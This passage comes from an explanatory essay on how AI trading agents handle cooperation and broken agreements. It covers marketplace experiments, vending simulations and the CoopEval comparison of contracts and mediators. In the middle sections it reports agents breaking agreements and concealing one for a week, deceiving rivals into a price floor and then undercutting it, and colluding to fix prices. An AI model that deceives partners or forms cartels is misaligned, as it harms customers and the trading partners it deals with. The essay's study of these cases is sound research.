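When agents share code, a teammate's failure is more likely to be an error than a betrayal. An agent that keeps merging a teammate's faulty changes will spend its time repairing them, while one that rejects all the teammate's later work may have to do that work itself. After a failure, an agent could first accept a small change that passes automated tests and is easy to undo. If it never stopped testing everything, it would have the same problem as agents that check until they run out of time.

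### What agents have done in real trade

The losses in these examples are projections, but agents already buy and sell real goods. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that choose the stock, prices and suppliers for seven vending machines in company offices. Agents also negotiate contracts with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), and companies are still working out how much authority to give them.

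Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents traded on behalf of 69 employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In parallel runs whose deals were not carried out, some people had a weaker model as their agent. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. In one case, it sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model got $38 from the same buyer.

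People with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage and rated their deals equally fair. Similarly, the owner of an agent that forgives too much might not notice a series of small losses. But the market was not adversarial, and the experiment did not test what happens after a partner breaks a deal.

At least one agent has also given too much away, though to people and not to other agents. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal journalists talked a shop's agent into parting with a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory.

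Broken agreements between agents are easier to find in simulations. In a test that Andon Labs ran in 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 managed competing vending machines for a simulated year. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Vending Times (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one, and that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi and did not tell it for a week, while Opus 5 and Sol both undercut Kimi's prices.

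Opus 5 may have earned the most for other reasons, so the result doesn't prove that breaking agreements raises earnings. Restoring cooperation would also have harmed customers, because the agents were fixing prices, so an agent also has to judge whether the cooperation is worth restoring. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed price-fixing in five runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did.

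### Contracts and mediators

A platform where agents trade can make cooperation depend less on forgiveness. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this. It tested five models from 2024 and 2025, one of them both with and without reasoning, in the four kinds of game used in *The Memory Curse*.

In the repetition condition, agents kept the same partner and saw the last three rounds. In the reputation conditions, they changed partners every round but could see the new partner's recent record. Agents could also agree on a mediator to choose for them, or on a contract that required payments for certain moves. Each agent proposed a design for the mediator or contract, and the group voted.

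In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and a cooperator whose partner defects has no loss to forgive. A mediator can protect players similarly by cooperating for both if both use it and defecting for a player who uses it alone.

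The next table shows the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are calculated from the average payoffs in the paper.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no added rules | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
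| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Contracts and mediators worked best overall, mainly because of their results in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. Repetition did almost as well in the prisoner's dilemma and better than either in the trust game. In simple two-player exchanges, agents that keep the same partner may therefore need contracts less than the overall scores suggest.

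Agents cooperated less when partners changed. Adding information about the partner's earlier partners lowered the overall score from 0.32 to 0.23. Under both kinds of reputation, agents defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In their written reasoning, agents often mentioned uncertainty about the partner's intentions. An agent that meets someone else's former partner may not know whether an earlier defection was exploitation or justified retaliation.

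### Rules outside the agent, judgement within it

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde argues for changing the rules because a platform's designer can't control the goals of the agents that use it. Instructions and training can make some agents more cooperative, but other agents' owners may not use them, and selfish agents may outcompete the cooperative ones.

*CoopEval* tested the effect of such competition by simulating populations in which better-scoring models became more common. The average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 without added rules, but rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediators or contracts. The researchers did not calculate this for reputation.

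However, these games enforced the contracts automatically, and every move was visible. A real platform would have to establish whether the data arrived, decide who was at fault and collect the payment. Contracts can also help sustain a cartel, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support collusion.

Even under good rules, the agents' own judgement still mattered. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator their group had chosen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous under contracts. In the public goods game, it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects, although its results varied widely between runs.

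Agents also need judgement where no contract applies, or where enforcing one would cost more than the loss. In TASMAN, advice on using trust led Grok agents to make more deals under the same rules. Anthropic has sought similar guidance, consulting law firms on how they represent a client without crushing the other side, according to Loupia (2026) in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*.

A better-behaved agent may be easier to exploit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that joined price cartels less often than its predecessors but performed worse in the business simulation. According to a post reproduced by Backlist, one of the model's weaknesses was that it was not robust against adversarial agents. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version of the simulation with adversarial suppliers and delays, so researchers could use it to test whether an agent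 drops suppliers that cheat and keeps those that are merely late.

Outside rules can also make it safer for an agent to forgive. In the earlier calculation, an offer that loses the agent 30 points is never worthwhile with ten rounds left. If an escrow service held the payment until delivery and reduced the loss to 1 point, the same offer would need only a 5% chance of success, though the agent would still have to decide to make it.
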